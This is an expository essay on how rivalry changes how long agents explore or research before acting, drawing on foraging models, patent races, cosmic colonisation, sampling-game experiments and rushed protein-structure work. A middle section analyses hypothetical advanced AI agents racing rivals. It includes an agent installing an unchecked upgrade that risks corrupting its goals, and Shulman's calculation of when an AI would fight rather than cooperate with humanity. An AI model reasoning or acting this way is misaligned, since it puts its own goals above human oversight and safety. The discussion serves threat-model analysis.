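Suppose the best exploration rate would keep an agent away from the near reward for 1,200 steps, 200 of them at the distant one. R* is then 6. If R is 4, a lone agent would gain 800 by exploring and lose 1,200, so it should stay. A rival at the near site would reduce the opportunity cost of exploring to 600 and leave the gain at 800, so the agent should explore.

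The second agent doesn't have the same reason to leave. Once its rival is away, it has the near reward to itself, whereas it might have to share the distant reward if it reached it. Wolfe and Plotkin prove that an agent's gain from exploring is never larger when its rival also explores. As the distant reward grows, the equilibrium changes from both agents staying, to one staying and one exploring, to both exploring. In a narrow range between the last two, either outcome can be an equilibrium.

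One case in that range has d = 4, R = 2.1 and a discount factor that makes the agents look about 5,000 steps ahead. A lone agent would explore, since it could collect over 6,000 from the distant site and only 5,000 by staying. With two agents, some equilibria have one agent staying and the other exploring at a rate of 0.30, for a combined payoff of 11,082. In these equilibria, rivalry stops one agent from exploring. In another equilibrium, both explore at a rate of 0.28, for a combined payoff of 9,357, or 84% of the best stable outcome.

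Both agents would be better off if either one stayed. When both explore, they leave the near reward uncollected much of the time and often share the distant one. But neither can do better by changing its own rate while the other continues at 0.28.

Wolfe and Plotkin also simulated agents that adjust their exploration rates in small steps, each time choosing whichever nearby rate does best against the rival's current rate. From 83% of starting points, both agents ended up exploring. The percentage depends on the chosen parameters, but the simulation shows that rivals can settle on too much exploration even when a better stable outcome exists.

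Competing agents can also settle on too little exploration. When the distant reward is at least two steps away, a very low exploration rate gives an agent less total reward than not exploring, because it keeps leaving the near reward and almost never reaches the distant one. Two agents that start with very low rates and change them gradually may therefore both stay at the near reward, even if the distant one is large. A lone agent that adjusts its rate in the same way can also get stuck, so rivalry isn't the cause.

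Agents can do better if each receives a signal when its rival finds the distant reward and can then change its exploration rate. In the same case, both agents explore at a rate of 0.36 until one succeeds, after which the other stays at the near site. Their combined payoff rises to 11,362, more than any pair of fixed rates can achieve without the signal. The signal does no harm here because the rival's best response to a success is to stay at the near site. In Brânzei and Peres's game, by contrast, an agent avoids exploring because its rival would copy a success. The signal can't help if neither agent explores.

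The model also allows a comparison between crowding and the risk of losing an opportunity. Suppose the site may be exhausted at any step, sending both agents to a new one where they must start again. This hazard shortens the agents' effective horizon, which raises R*. For an agent with a horizon of T steps, Wolfe and Plotkin's approximation for long distances is

R* ≈ 2d / ln(T/d²)

At a distance of 20 steps, R* is about 7 for a horizon of 100,000 steps. A hazard that cut the horizon to 5,000 steps would raise R* to about 16, but crowding from a rival that stayed at the near site would lower the ratio needed for exploration to about 8, almost offsetting the hazard's effect.

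The comparison is limited because neither agent can exclude the other from the distant reward, so neither has a reason to reach it first. The model applies best when competition reduces what an agent earns from a known option and leaves other options available.

### Pace, duration and breadth

Competition can change the pace of an agent's research (how much it does per unit of time), the duration (how long it researches before acting), and the breadth (the range of questions or options it studies). These don't always change in the same direction.

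Suppose the mining company can again claim its plot without proof of ore and has a 40% chance of losing it over a year. This time, it can hire extra rigs and finish the same drilling in three months. The chance of losing the plot in those three months is about 12%, so drilling first is worth about $53 million, compared with $36 million for claiming at once. The company should therefore pay up to about $17 million extra for the faster survey. With no rival and no discounting, it should pay nothing extra. The rival makes the company drill four times as fast, and the company still learns just as much before it decides.

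In the patent race with yearly payments and a 5% discount rate, going from two firms to ten nearly doubles each firm's annual spending, but it shortens the race so much that each firm's expected total spending falls from about $17 million to $5 million. At a 1% discount rate, adding a first rival to a lone firm cuts the time that firm expects to spend on research from 11 years to about 18 months, but raises its expected total spending from about $9 million to $17 million.

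A larger research budget is poor evidence that an agent will know more when it acts. If a rival's arrival makes a company double its monthly research but act in a third of the time, the company will have done only two thirds as much research when it acts. A shorter delay doesn't show that the company has done less research either, because its monthly research may have increased enough to make up for the lost time.

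Competition can also broaden or narrow what agents study. In Wolfe and Plotkin's model, crowding at a site can lead one of two agents to look for a reward that neither would have sought alone. In a patent race, ten firms may spend far more than one firm would, but all look for the same invention. A mining company hurrying to file a claim might hire more rigs but drill only where the results could affect that claim, and leave the wider region's geology for later.

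## What the argument implies for advanced AI agents with long-term goals

The prizes discussed so far have been things like a mine, a patent or a group of customers. Arguments about advanced AI often concern a much larger prize, the matter and energy in every galaxy a spacecraft could reach. An AI system that wanted as many paperclips as possible, no matter when or where, could use all of it. Such an agent would care about events billions of years away, so if a long horizon can ever lead an agent to keep doing research despite competition, it should do so here.

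### An agent with no rivals

Even an agent with no rivals loses access to resources by waiting, because the universe is expanding and distant galaxies keep moving out of reach. Ord (2021) calculates the size of this loss in *The Edges of Our Universe*. On the standard cosmological model, in which the expansion accelerates, nothing that leaves Earth now can ever reach a galaxy more than 16.5 billion light-years away today. About 20 billion galaxies lie within that distance, and the limit shrinks by about one light-year a year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so each year of delay reduces the reachable volume by about three parts in 16.5 billion. This is about one part in 5 billion, or three galaxies.

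A delay of a million years would put about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies out of reach, and a delay of a billion years about 20%. These proportions hardly change for ships travelling at speeds from 2% to 100% of the speed of light. If the universe's expansion turned out not to accelerate, the limits on which galaxies can be reached might not apply.

Ord concludes that a year's delay is worthwhile if it improves the speed of the ships, the chance of success or the quality of what happens in each galaxy by one part in 5 billion. Under the stopping rule, an agent should continue its research while W′ > h(W − L) + rW + c. With no rivals, the hazard rate h is zero, and the expansion of the universe acts like a discount rate r of 0.00000002% a year.

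*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) first considers the loss from delay in absolute terms. If each star in our local supercluster could support 10 billion people, every second of delay in settling it would forgo more than ten trillion potential lives. But because galaxies last for billions of years and the delays people can realistically cause or prevent last for years or decades, the chance of settling it at all matters far more than the date. Bostrom estimates that reducing the risk of permanent failure by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

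Bostrom is advising utilitarians about humanity's future, but the arithmetic applies to any agent that adds up benefits across space and time with little or no discounting. It doesn't apply to an agent whose goal depends on something that may not last. Bostrom also considers utilitarians who care mainly about people alive now. They would have to weigh safety against speed, because those people might die before the technology that could save them arrived. An AI system whose only goal was to help one person would also have a reason to hurry, even without a rival.

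### What a rival does to the cost of a year

Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that a rival takes everything. This figure is only illustrative, since nobody knows the real one. A year of study then reduces the agent's expected prize by a tenth instead of by one part in 5 billion, a loss 500 million times as large. One second of delay loses the agent as much as about 17 years would without the rival. An extra percentage point of safety now justifies about five weeks of delay, compared with more than 10 million years on Bostrom's estimate.

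How much research the agent should give up depends on how quickly research reduces its risk of making a mistake. Suppose that acting at once carries a 50% chance of a mistake that permanently loses the agent the whole prize, and that each year of research reduces the remaining risk by a fifth.

| Years of study | Chance of a fatal mistake | Expected share of the prize with no rival | Expected share with a 10% yearly chance of losing it |
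|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 40% | 60% | 54% |
| 2 | 32% | 68% | 55% |
| 3 | 26% | 74% | 54% |
| 5 | 16% | 84% | 49% |
| 10 | 5% | 95% | 33% |

With no rival, the agent should study for about 90 years, until the chance of a fatal mistake is roughly one in a billion. It would have time to study for millions of years, but by then it would have almost nothing left to learn. With the rival, it should act after two years and accept a 32% risk, which is the mild form of the thesis. If the initial risk were below about 36%, the strong form would hold and the agent should act without studying.

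The hazard should include only losses that the agent could avoid by acting sooner. Suppose the rival has a 30% chance of winning even if the agent acts at once, and a 35% chance if the agent studies for a year first. The year of study then reduces the agent's chance of winning from 70% to 65%, a relative loss of about 7%. An agent that attributed the whole 35% to waiting would hurry far too much.

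### Colonists who race

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) describes a race that continues for many generations. Colonists settle a star system, build up resources there and launch ships towards other systems. Nobody can enforce property rights over an empty system, so the first ship to arrive gets it. The model assumes only that colonists differ in their values and are free to act on them, and it isn't specifically about AI.

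In this model, haste spreads even if most colonists don't want to hurry. Suppose each colony at the frontier founds two more on average. Some colonies could give up part of that growth in return for faster travel, and their descendants would pull ahead and become the new frontier. This continues until there is no growth left to give up, when only one of the seeds launched from a system survives to found a colony. *The Great Filter* similarly predicts that colonists who linger too long will be outnumbered and that probes will become faster and riskier.

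Yet Hanson proves that if seeds face a constant risk per light-year, colonies at the frontier wait to launch them until their own growth starts to slow, even though they could launch sooner. Suppose a colony has the resources to launch its first seed after 100 years. The number it could launch doubles every 10 years for the next 200 years, and then every 50 years. Seeds travel at half the speed of light, and half of those remaining fail every 10 light-years.

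After 150 years, the colony can launch 32 seeds, enough to expect one to survive a journey of 50 light-years. Including the time spent at home, the frontier would advance at 20% of the speed of light. The frontier advances fastest, at 29% of the speed of light, if the colony waits 300 years. It can then launch about a million seeds and expect one to survive a 400-year flight across 200 light-years. Waiting 400 years would lower the frontier's speed to 26% of the speed of light.

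These colonists build up resources with fixed technology, so the model doesn't directly show how much research they would do. But Hanson finds that they have unlimited patience for investments whose returns keep up with the frontier, and suggests that this may matter for future models of research. A better engine design might qualify, since a colony could radio it to colonies farther out, but a long study of one system's geology wouldn't if the results were useful only to those who stayed behind.

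In the model, competition also raises the value of one kind of research, finding out which systems are still open. Let ε be the chance that an occupied system looks open, divided by the chance that an open one does. If a fraction P of systems are occupied, the odds that a seed lands at an occupied system instead of an open one are εP/(1 − P). When half the systems are occupied, cutting ε from 0.1 to 0.01 raises a seed's chance of finding an open one from 91% to 99%. When 90% are occupied, the same reduction raises it from 53% to 92%. Hanson finds that colonists spend more on this information as open systems become scarcer.

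Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, shows when research that produces faster ships pays for itself within a race. If a ship would cover a distance L at speed v₁, it is worth waiting a time d to launch at a higher speed v₂ when

L/v₁ − L/v₂ > d

A journey of 100 light-years at a tenth of the speed of light takes 1,000 years, so a year of research is worthwhile if it makes the ship more than about 0.1% faster. For a journey of a billion light-years at close to the speed of light, an improvement of one part in a billion is enough. Rival groups may therefore all wait until their technology has matured. If they all wait, the group with the most resources would win, so a weaker group might do better to launch early and in secret, as Sandberg notes.

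Gathering resources first can also make up for a slow start. In one of Sandberg's examples, two groups race to a destination 200 light-years away. One has the energy to travel at 83% of the speed of light and arrives after 240 years. The other can manage only 55% and would take about 360 years. If it first collects resources from nearby stars, it can arrive after 214 years, but it would lose the race if it collected for less than 7 years or more than 40. The faster group could also gather resources first, and the result depends on its not doing so.

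Sandberg disagrees with Hanson about how much of the universe's resources a race would consume. Hanson's colonists make many short journeys, so selection has many generations to favor speed. Ships that crossed directly between galaxies would need only a few generations, and launching them would take little energy compared with the energy they could reach. Selection would then have less time to remove colonists who stopped to study.

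### Races that an agent can win only by research

Bostrom's example, an agent trying to become the first superintelligence, is also in a race. If its goals are fairly unbounded, it has a strong reason to improve its own mind to get ahead of others, so competition encourages it to do research.

As in a patent race, an agent that stops its research early can't claim the prize. In the stopping rule, W is close to zero until the research succeeds, because what the agent already knows isn't enough to win. Since the agent would gain little by acting now, it has little to lose by waiting, even when the hazard is high. It therefore has strong reason to continue its research, and to work faster if it can.

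But the race encourages only research that brings success closer. Suppose the agent has designed an upgrade that would give it a decisive lead, but there is a 10% chance that the upgrade would corrupt its goals. A three-month check would find and fix any fault. If the agent has a 10% chance per year of losing the race, its chance of losing during the check is about 2.6%. That is lower than the risk of corruption, so it should run the check. If the yearly chance were above about 34%, the chance of losing during the check would exceed 10%, and the agent should install the upgrade unchecked. Competition could lead the same agent to do more research on its abilities and less on the safety of its upgrades.

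Bostrom's argument that advanced agents would try to perfect their technology is about a singleton, which faces no significant rivals and so has time to develop whatever would help it shape the world. Self-replicating space probes and very precise manufacturing would serve almost any goal. But Bostrom acknowledges that a singleton with a very high discount rate might not bother to develop some of these technologies. The risk of losing to a rival can have the same effect as a high discount rate, so an agent with rivals might neglect technologies that would be useful only after the contest. It might also develop weapons or fast ships that a singleton wouldn't need.

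One agent might face both situations in turn, first racing to improve its mind until it has an unbeatable lead, then studying without time pressure as a singleton. The pressure to skip research would be greatest in between, if the agent already knew enough to win but a rival could still win first.

### When rivals can make a deal

Rivals might also avoid the race by agreeing to share the prize. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, asks when an AI system would gain more from cooperation than from conflict with humanity. Omohundro's drives seem most threatening in a system that is sure to win. Shulman argues that a system that might lose is less dangerous because it is less likely to succeed and has less reason to try, since it might do better by cooperating.

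The choice depends on the value of cooperation compared with those of victory and defeat. An agent that maximises expected utility should fight only if its chance of winning is above

(value of cooperation − value of defeat) / (value of victory − value of defeat)

If victory is worth 100, defeat 0 and cooperation 40, the agent should fight if it has more than a 40% chance of winning. If cooperation is worth 90, it needs more than a 90% chance. This is why Shulman suggests that, if reliably safe systems aren't feasible, developers could build systems whose demands take few resources to satisfy. People could also make credible commitments that narrow the gap between what a system gets by cooperating and what it could get by force.

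Shulman's argument is about conflict, but deals of this kind would also relieve time pressure. An agreement to divide the prize lowers h, because the rival no longer threatens the agent's share. A promise to compensate the loser raises L. Suppose two equal rivals face the 50% risk of a fatal mistake from the earlier example. If both act immediately, each has a 50% chance of winning and, if it wins, a 50% chance of ruining the prize, so each has an expected share of 25%. If they agree to split the prize evenly and study as long as an agent without rivals would, each has an expected share of almost 50%.

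Such a deal needs enforcement. Bostrom suggests that an agent could make keeping its promises a final goal and let others verify the change. Two agents might even merge by building a single successor with a compromise goal. In either case, each must be able to inspect the other well enough to rule out deception or a hidden copy that isn't bound by the deal. A newcomer that never joined the deal could also restart the race.

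Colonists have to reach a deal before their ships leave, because distance makes enforcement harder. Hanson points out that property rights would be especially hard to enforce on ships travelling at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Hanson (2008) argues that how our descendants treat the frontier depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. Sandberg warns of major waste if groups lose contact before agreeing on good ground rules.

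Giving agents more time to study can make a deal between them less safe. Suppose victory is worth 100 to an agent, defeat 0 and cooperation 60, and the agent thinks it is equally likely to have a 90% or a 10% chance of winning. Without further research, its overall chance is 50%, so it cooperates and gets 60. If it could find out which chance it had while the offer remained open, it would fight in the first case and cooperate in the second, for an average of 75. The research raises the agent's average payoff by 15, but half the time it leads to a war that would not otherwise have happened.

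### Copies that study while others claim

An AI agent might be able to study and act at the same time. Bostrom notes that software agents could easily make exact duplicates of themselves, so some copies could study while others claimed resources. The research would then cause no delay, so the hazard and discount terms would drop out of the rule, leaving only c, the computing power and materials that the studying copies use.

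Having some copies do research while others make claims works only if the copies making the claims don't need the results. If the research is meant to find out whether a claim would be a fatal mistake, sending half the copies ahead doesn't avoid the mistake. The copies also have to keep the same goals, or the agent will have created rivals.

Study also uses resources that an agent could put into the race. If two equal rivals each have a chance of winning in proportion to the resources they put into the race, an agent that diverts 10% of its resources to study lowers its chance only from 50% to about 47%. But in Sandberg's simplest model, the group with more resources gives all its probes extra speed and reaches every target first. An agent that diverts even 1% could then lose the whole race. The danger disappears once both groups' probes reach the highest speed that dust, radiation and engineering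 allow, because further spending no longer makes them faster.

### Claiming first and studying later

An agent often needs to know far less to claim a resource than to use it well. If it can claim a galaxy before deciding what to do with it, it can do its research afterwards. In the earlier example, suppose the whole 50% risk came from how the agent would use the prize. It could then claim the prize at once, study for 90 years and expect to keep almost all of its value, compared with 55% if it had to finish its research first.

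Once the agent has claimed the resource, h falls to zero if nobody can take it away. Before the claim, W′ falls, because the agent could do most of its learning just as well later. This protects the agent's long-term interest in knowledge but also strengthens the case for acting before doing research.

Cosmic resources suit this plan unusually well. Ord explains that erasing a bit of information takes less energy at lower temperatures, and the universe is cooling. In principle, a civilisation that waited 500 billion years could do a trillion times as much computation with the same energy. Some researchers have questioned the approach, and it may be impossible to build hardware that works at such low temperatures. But if the approach is physically possible, an agent that wants computation should put off using most of its resources anyway, so it loses very little by studying how to use them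 in the meantime.

The plan requires secure claims to resources. Sandberg assumes that claims are inviolable because a technologically mature owner could destroy its resources before an invader took them, leaving the invader with a loss. This wouldn't deter an invader with a goal other than acquiring the resources, such as denying them to the owner.

It also requires that the agent still be able to make the important choices after claiming resources. A space probe, for example, could receive new instructions after launch. A radio signal sent a year after a probe travelling at 99% of the speed of light would catch up with it in 99 years, a small part of a journey lasting millions of years. The agent could therefore launch the probe before deciding what it should build, but would first have to check that the receiver worked and that the probe would follow new instructions, because a fault in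 either could make every later correction useless.

### Thinking faster than events

An AI agent that thinks faster than a human could do a human year's worth of study in less than a year. Bostrom expects a software agent to value algorithms that let its mind run faster on the same hardware, and says a superintelligence could use extra computing power to run faster. Faster thought raises W′, the amount the agent gains from research per unit of outside time. At a million times human speed, a year's worth of thought would take about 32 seconds. With a 10% yearly hazard, the agent would have about a one in ten million chance of losing the prize in that time.

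Smaller gains in speed also matter. If the agent in the earlier example could study ten times as fast, it should study for about 13 months instead of two years, and it would still complete more research. Its chance of a fatal mistake would then be about 4%, compared with 32% at the original speed, and its expected share of the prize would rise from 55% to 85%.

Faster thinking helps less when research depends on the outside world. If a year-long study consists of nine months of thought and three months of waiting for experiments, even infinitely fast thought would leave the three months of waiting. The chance of losing the prize would fall from 10% to 2.6% at best.

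Speed also doesn't help much against a rival that has gained the same speed. If both agents think a thousand times faster and thought is all that limits their progress, the rival's threat per calendar year also grows about a thousandfold, so the agent's chance of losing during a given amount of thought stays the same. An AI system racing against human institutions might therefore have plenty of time to think, while two AI systems of equal speed could be under as much pressure as two human companies.

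### Mistakes nobody can undo

Irreversible mistakes give the agent the strongest reason to study before acting, because research that prevents one can greatly raise W. This is why the agent in the earlier example with a 50% risk of a fatal mistake studied for two years despite the rival. Studying first makes sense only if the risk is large enough for study to make a difference and study reduces it quickly. But losing to the rival is also irreversible, so irreversibility alone doesn't justify caution.

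What matters is how bad the agent's own mistake would be compared with losing the race. With the same 10% yearly hazard, and with each year of study still removing a fifth of the risk, the agent should study first in these cases:

| How bad the two outcomes are | Study first if the initial risk of a fatal mistake is above |
|---|---|
| The mistake and defeat are equally bad | 36% |
| Success is worth 1, defeat 0 and the mistake −1 | 18% |
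| Success is worth 1, the mistake 0 and defeat −1 | 71% |

An agent that wants paperclips might assign zero value both to losing to a rival and to failing through its own mistake, since it gets no paperclips either way. If its mistake could also destroy factories that the rival would have left alone, it should be more careful. An agent that regards its rival's victory as a catastrophe should accept much larger risks to prevent it, even if it is as patient as the first agent and would learn as much from another year of study.

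## How people search and do research when rivals are present

The calculations so far concern what an ideal agent should do about a rival, and people don't always follow them. Researchers have studied how people make the same choice in laboratory games and in real scientific work.

### A game of search with one rival

*Rivals in the dark*, by Phillips, Hertwig and colleagues, introduced the competitive sampling game, in which two people learn about the same two options and compete for the better one. Phillips (2014) describes the experiment in full in *Adaptive Information Search and Judgment Strategies in Solitary and Competitive Tasks*.

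Each option is an urn of 100 virtual balls marked with gains and losses. In every round, each player draws a ball from either urn for free, looks at its value and puts it back. Players can see which urn their rival draws from but not the value of the ball. The first player to stop chooses an urn, and the rival gets the other one. If both stop in the same round and want the same urn, chance decides who gets it. Each player's payment depends on the average value of the balls in their urn.

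Of the 180 University of Basel students who took part, 36 played alone and 144 played in pairs, with a new random pairing for each of five games. Those who played alone drew a median of 18 balls before choosing, while those in pairs drew a median of one, the fewest the rules allowed.

Part of that drop comes from the rules, because the faster player ends the search for both. To measure this, the researchers randomly paired solitary players' searches after the fact and kept the shorter one from each pair. The median was still 11, so most of the reduction came from people changing how they searched. Because everyone had to draw at least once, the experiment can't show whether some players would have chosen without any research.

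Solitary players got the better urn 71% of the time. In the competitive games, the player who chose first got it 58% of the time and the other player 42%. One player always got the better urn and the other the worse one, so their combined payoff would have been the same however much they learned. In the earlier venture, by contrast, skipping the test left both agents worse off. The sampling game therefore measures how strongly people react to a rival, but provides little evidence about what rivals jointly lose by hurrying.

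Players who chose after drawing one ball usually took the urn it came from if the ball was a gain, and the other urn, which they hadn't sampled, if it was a loss. This rule fits 88% of their choices. But half of the players whose first ball was a gain stopped drawing at that point, compared with 21% of those whose first ball was a loss. Phillips suggests that people may dislike choosing an option they know nothing about.

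### When one draw is enough

The researchers also simulated the game with 10,000 random pairs of urns. A player who chooses first gets the better urn 63% of the time after one draw, 74% after two and 80% after five. Most of the benefit of research comes early, but the risk that the rival will choose first lasts as long as the search.

Suppose the rival plans to draw eight times. The best plan is to draw seven times, which gives an 83% chance of getting the better urn. Drawing only five times lowers the chance to 80%, but drawing nine times lowers it to 16%, because the rival will already have chosen. A player who doesn't know the rival's plan should therefore stop well before the rival is likely to. The simulations give these results for different kinds of rivals:

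| How long rivals search | Best number of draws | Chance of getting the better urn |
|---|---|---|
| About 30 draws on average, with little variation | 18 | 88% |
| Anywhere from 1 to 50 draws, all equally likely | 6 | 76% |
| As long as people who play alone, 18 draws on average | 4 | 74% |
| About 3 draws on average | 1 | 59% |

In the second case, the rival draws between 25 and 26 times on average, but the best plan is to draw six times. So uncertainty about a rival can cut research sharply even if most rivals are slow. Drawing once is the only plan that gives a player at least an even chance against every possible rival.

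If the students thought a rival might stop anywhere from 1 to 50 draws, they searched too little. Against the very fast rivals they actually faced, one draw was about right. They seem to have been fast from the start rather than learned to be, since losing the first choice in one game didn't make a player quicker in the next, and players didn't find out what they had won until the end of the session.

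Drawing one ball works in these simulations because the first ball is usually a fair guide to the urn. It would work badly if most balls were small gains and a few were enormous losses, because the player would probably see a gain and take the urn. A rival who also drew only once would probably make the same mistake.

### What makes people wait longer

In *To act fast or to bide time?*, Markant, Phillips and colleagues tested whether people still hurry when they know that a short search may miss something important. They told players that each option had a common outcome, worth between −20 and 20 points, that came up 80% of the time, and a rare one worth between −200 and 200. An ideal player picks the better of two options 59% of the time after seeing one common outcome, 81% of the time after seeing one rare outcome, and almost always after 16 draws.

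In the first experiment, 84 pairs of online workers each played eight games together. Half of the pairs competed. In the other half, players saw what their partners chose but could keep drawing and take either option. Players in both groups had to wait for their partners in each round, so impatience can't explain a difference between the groups. The competitors drew 2.1 times on average and the others 5.1 times. Competitors saw neither rare outcome in 65% of their games, compared with 40% for the others.

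In the first game, the first player in a pair to stop drew about as many times with competition as without it. Over the following games, players with competition searched less and those without it searched more. The odds that the search became shorter from game one to game two were 3.4 times as high when the player who had lost the first choice in game one made it in game two as when the same player chose first in both.

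Phillips didn't find this effect, possibly because players in that experiment faced a random opponent in each game. Losing to someone you will meet again is better evidence of how long you can safely wait next time than losing to a random opponent. Still, Markant and colleagues show that people can learn to skip research after playing against one fast rival.

In a second experiment, 490 people competed in pairs for either two or four options. They drew about 1.7 times with two options and 2.6 times with four. When there are four options, the player who comes second still has three to choose from, so a rival is less of a threat. This is like having a better fallback (a higher L) in the stopping rule. But players made fewer draws per option with four options (about 0.65) than with two (about 0.83).

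The researchers expected people to search longer if they learned after each game what their option was worth, because they could then see what they lost by choosing with little or no information. This feedback made no difference, even when players also learned what their rival's option was worth.

Across three experiments, the researchers conclude that people adjust their search to the number of options and to the balance of gains and losses. In the model that best fits their decisions, people weigh the value of another draw against the risk that a rival will choose first. This resembles the stopping rule more than a fixed habit of rushing. However, the adjustments are small in absolute terms. Doubling the number of options added about one draw, and in 49% of the games with four options, the first player to choose still hadn't seen a rare outcome.

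### When a short search misleads

A rival might make people search more efficiently, by cutting draws that add little, or just make them search less. Frey (2020), in *Decisions from experience*, compared these possibilities in an experiment with 277 people.

Frey used what psychologists call kind and wicked environments. In a kind environment, a few draws give a fair picture of each option. In Frey's version, one option usually gives about two points more than the other and is also better on average. In the wicked versions, the usual difference is the same, but one option also has extreme outcomes that make the averages differ by 40 points. These outcomes come up 40% of the time in the moderately wicked version and 20% in the extremely wicked one. A short search often misses them and makes the worse option look better.

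People drew 14 times on average when they searched alone and 4 times when they competed, and the type of environment did not affect the reduction. If someone in the extremely wicked environment divides four draws evenly between the two options, only two draws come from the option with extreme outcomes, and there is a 64% chance that both miss them. With 14 draws, the chance of missing them is 21%. Four draws would usually lead to the wrong choice in this environment, but would lose almost nothing in the kind one. According to a University of Basel summary of the project, the reduced search was especially harmful in wicked environments.

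People who searched alone also failed to adjust, so competition isn't the only reason. One explanation is that people can't tell how wicked an environment is until they have searched it for a while. Markant's players, by contrast, could see at once whether there were two options or four, and they responded to the number. If this explanation is right, rivals do the most harm when an agent needs some research to find out how much more research it needs.

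Frey also considers how long searching takes, measuring each person's average seconds per draw and estimating the expected return from each possible number of draws. The most efficient search is the one that takes the least time per unit of expected return. By this standard, the short searches under competition may be efficient, even in the wicked environments.

The search that takes the least time per point isn't always the best one. Suppose a two-second search earns 10 points and a ten-second search earns 40. The first is more efficient, at 0.2 seconds per point against 0.25, but the second earns 30 more points in eight more seconds. The longer search is better unless the person could earn more than 30 points elsewhere in that extra time. Frey's result shows that brief searches can be efficient, but it doesn't show that people should search no longer.

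### An experiment in which competitors increased exploration

Palencia and Osman report the opposite result in *Investigating the exploration-exploitation trade-off in dynamic environments with multiple agents*. In their experiment, competition led people to explore more, and threats led them to explore less. Their conference abstract gives no sample size or effect size, so the result deserves less weight than the others.

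The tasks also differ. In the sampling games, the urns never change, drawing earns nothing, and the first player to choose ends the search. Palencia and Osman studied dynamic environments, where knowledge can become outdated, so people have a continuing reason to explore. They also describe exploration as lowering short-term performance, whereas a draw from an urn is free.

The two results may be compatible, because the rival in a sampling game is also a threat that can end a player's research at any moment and take the better option. A competitor that couldn't do this might encourage exploration, for example by crowding a known reward, as in Wolfe and Plotkin's foraging model. Palencia and Osman don't explain what their competitors and threats could do to a player, so this explanation is a guess.

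### Rushed work on important proteins

Animals outside the laboratory also search less when others are present. Phillips describes research by Rotjan, Chabot and Lewis (2010) on hermit crabs, which live in empty seashells. A crab that is alone when it finds a shell checks the outside for holes and weak points, then tests the fit before moving in. When several crabs find a shell together, the nearest one takes only a brief look before deciding.

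Scientists face a similar choice over much longer periods. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) study structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. As in the Researcher's Dilemma model, a scientist who keeps improving a result risks losing credit to a rival who publishes first. Hill and Stein add a stage in which scientists decide how much to invest in starting each project. Important projects attract more investment and therefore more rivals.

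In Hill and Stein's model, unlike in the earlier examples, higher stakes lead scientists to hurry, because a bigger prize raises the chance of losing to a rival. The model predicts that scientists will hurry most when they work on the most important questions.

Structural biology is a good field for testing this prediction because the quality of the work is unusually easy to measure. Scientists commonly fire X-rays at a protein crystal, fit a model of the protein to the resulting pattern, and upload the structure to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive records how detailed the X-ray data are, how well the model fits them, and how many of the model's bond angles are chemically implausible. Hill and Stein combine these measures into one quality score. Citations would be a poor measure of quality because even a poor structure of a famous protein may attract many.

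Hill and Stein use citations to estimate a project's potential, meaning how important it would have looked before anyone started it. They predict how highly cited a protein structure would be from facts available in advance, such as the type of protein, the organism it comes from and the number of earlier papers about it. These predictions are rough, accounting for about 18% of the variation in citation rankings. They then compare structures at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th.

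Among 16,215 protein structures from ordinary university and company laboratories, each the first for its protein, about 6% of the low-potential ones were in a race with another team, and the share was nearly 4 percentage points higher for high-potential ones. This count is narrow because it includes a rival only if the rival had already uploaded its own structure when the winner's became public. Teams also completed high-potential structures about two and a half months (11%) sooner than low-potential ones.

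Work on the most promising proteins was 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality than work on the least promising. If the scores follow a bell curve, this is equivalent to dropping from the median to about the 24th percentile. Smaller teams don't explain the gap, since papers on the most promising proteins averaged about 7.5 authors, compared with 6.5 for the least promising.

The speed figures are less reliable than the quality figures because they cover only the time between the X-ray experiment and the upload. Growing a good crystal comes first and can take longest, but nobody recorded when that work began.

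### Is competition really the cause?

Hill and Stein find that adjusting for protein size shrinks the gap in structure quality between high- and low-potential proteins by only about 10%, even though larger proteins tend to have lower-quality structures. Important proteins might still be harder to study for reasons other than size, though biologists have struggled to predict which proteins will crystallise well.

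Another possibility is that less careful scientists choose more important proteins. To test this, Hill and Stein compare projects led by the same scientist. The gap in quality falls from 0.7 to about 0.5 standard deviations, so the choice of projects may explain some of it. The estimated difference in speed also shrinks and is no longer statistically significant. The quality gap remains among papers in the same journal, so differences in journals' standards are unlikely to explain it.

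The most informative comparison is with structural-genomics consortia, publicly funded groups that map a wide variety of proteins. Their scientists have less reason to care about being first, and publish papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for ordinary laboratories. Quality falls with potential more steeply in ordinary laboratories than in the consortia, which should not happen if important proteins are just harder to map. The consortia also spent slightly more time on high-potential structures than on others, while ordinary laboratories spent less.

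The consortia were more than a year faster on average, partly because they often didn't write a paper. The average quality of their work was also higher, but they tended to study smaller, simpler proteins, so this doesn't show that haste is harmless. Hill and Stein avoid this problem by comparing how each group's work changes with potential, rather than the groups' averages. Their method could still mislead if difficulty rose faster with potential for one group than for the other. Only the difference between the groups can be clearly attributed to competition, so the full 0.7 may overstate its effect.

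Hill and Stein also surveyed researchers from several fields and randomly varied how competitive a project appeared. Researchers who thought a project was very competitive said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. Random assignment rules out the possibility that competitive projects were harder, although people may not do what they say in a survey. The survey and the archive have different weaknesses, so their agreement makes a causal effect of competition more likely.

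Much of the lost quality returns later, when someone uploads a better structure of the same protein. In this sense, competition delays research more than it prevents it. But the improvement usually requires a new experiment, which costs about $120,000, more than it would have cost the first team to take more time. Hill and Stein estimate that since 1971 scientists have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion improving structures that earlier teams had rushed.

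### How much scientists have to fear from rivals

Losing a race to publish first hurts scientists less than many of them think. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) finds that teams that lose a race are only 2.6% less likely to publish. According to an article from iSchools, an association of information schools, they are also nearly 20% less likely to publish in a top journal. The article adds that the 877 structural biologists Hill and Stein surveyed considerably overestimated both the chance of losing a race and the penalty for losing.

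A scientist with such beliefs may stop too early even from a selfish point of view. Suppose a paper is worth 50 to its author now and another month of work would add 4. If a rival has a 5% chance of publishing during that month, and the paper would then still be worth 40, the expected loss from waiting is about 0.5, so the author should continue. An author who believed that the chance was 10% and that the paper would then be worthless would expect to lose 5 and would publish at once.

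Sometimes a scientist gains by letting someone else go first. The protein structures that the consortia made public have made it easier for other teams to solve related ones, so a team may do better to free-ride, waiting for a related structure before starting work on its own protein. Waiting helps only if the teams are working on different proteins, because if both want credit for the same one, the team that waits loses the credit to the other.

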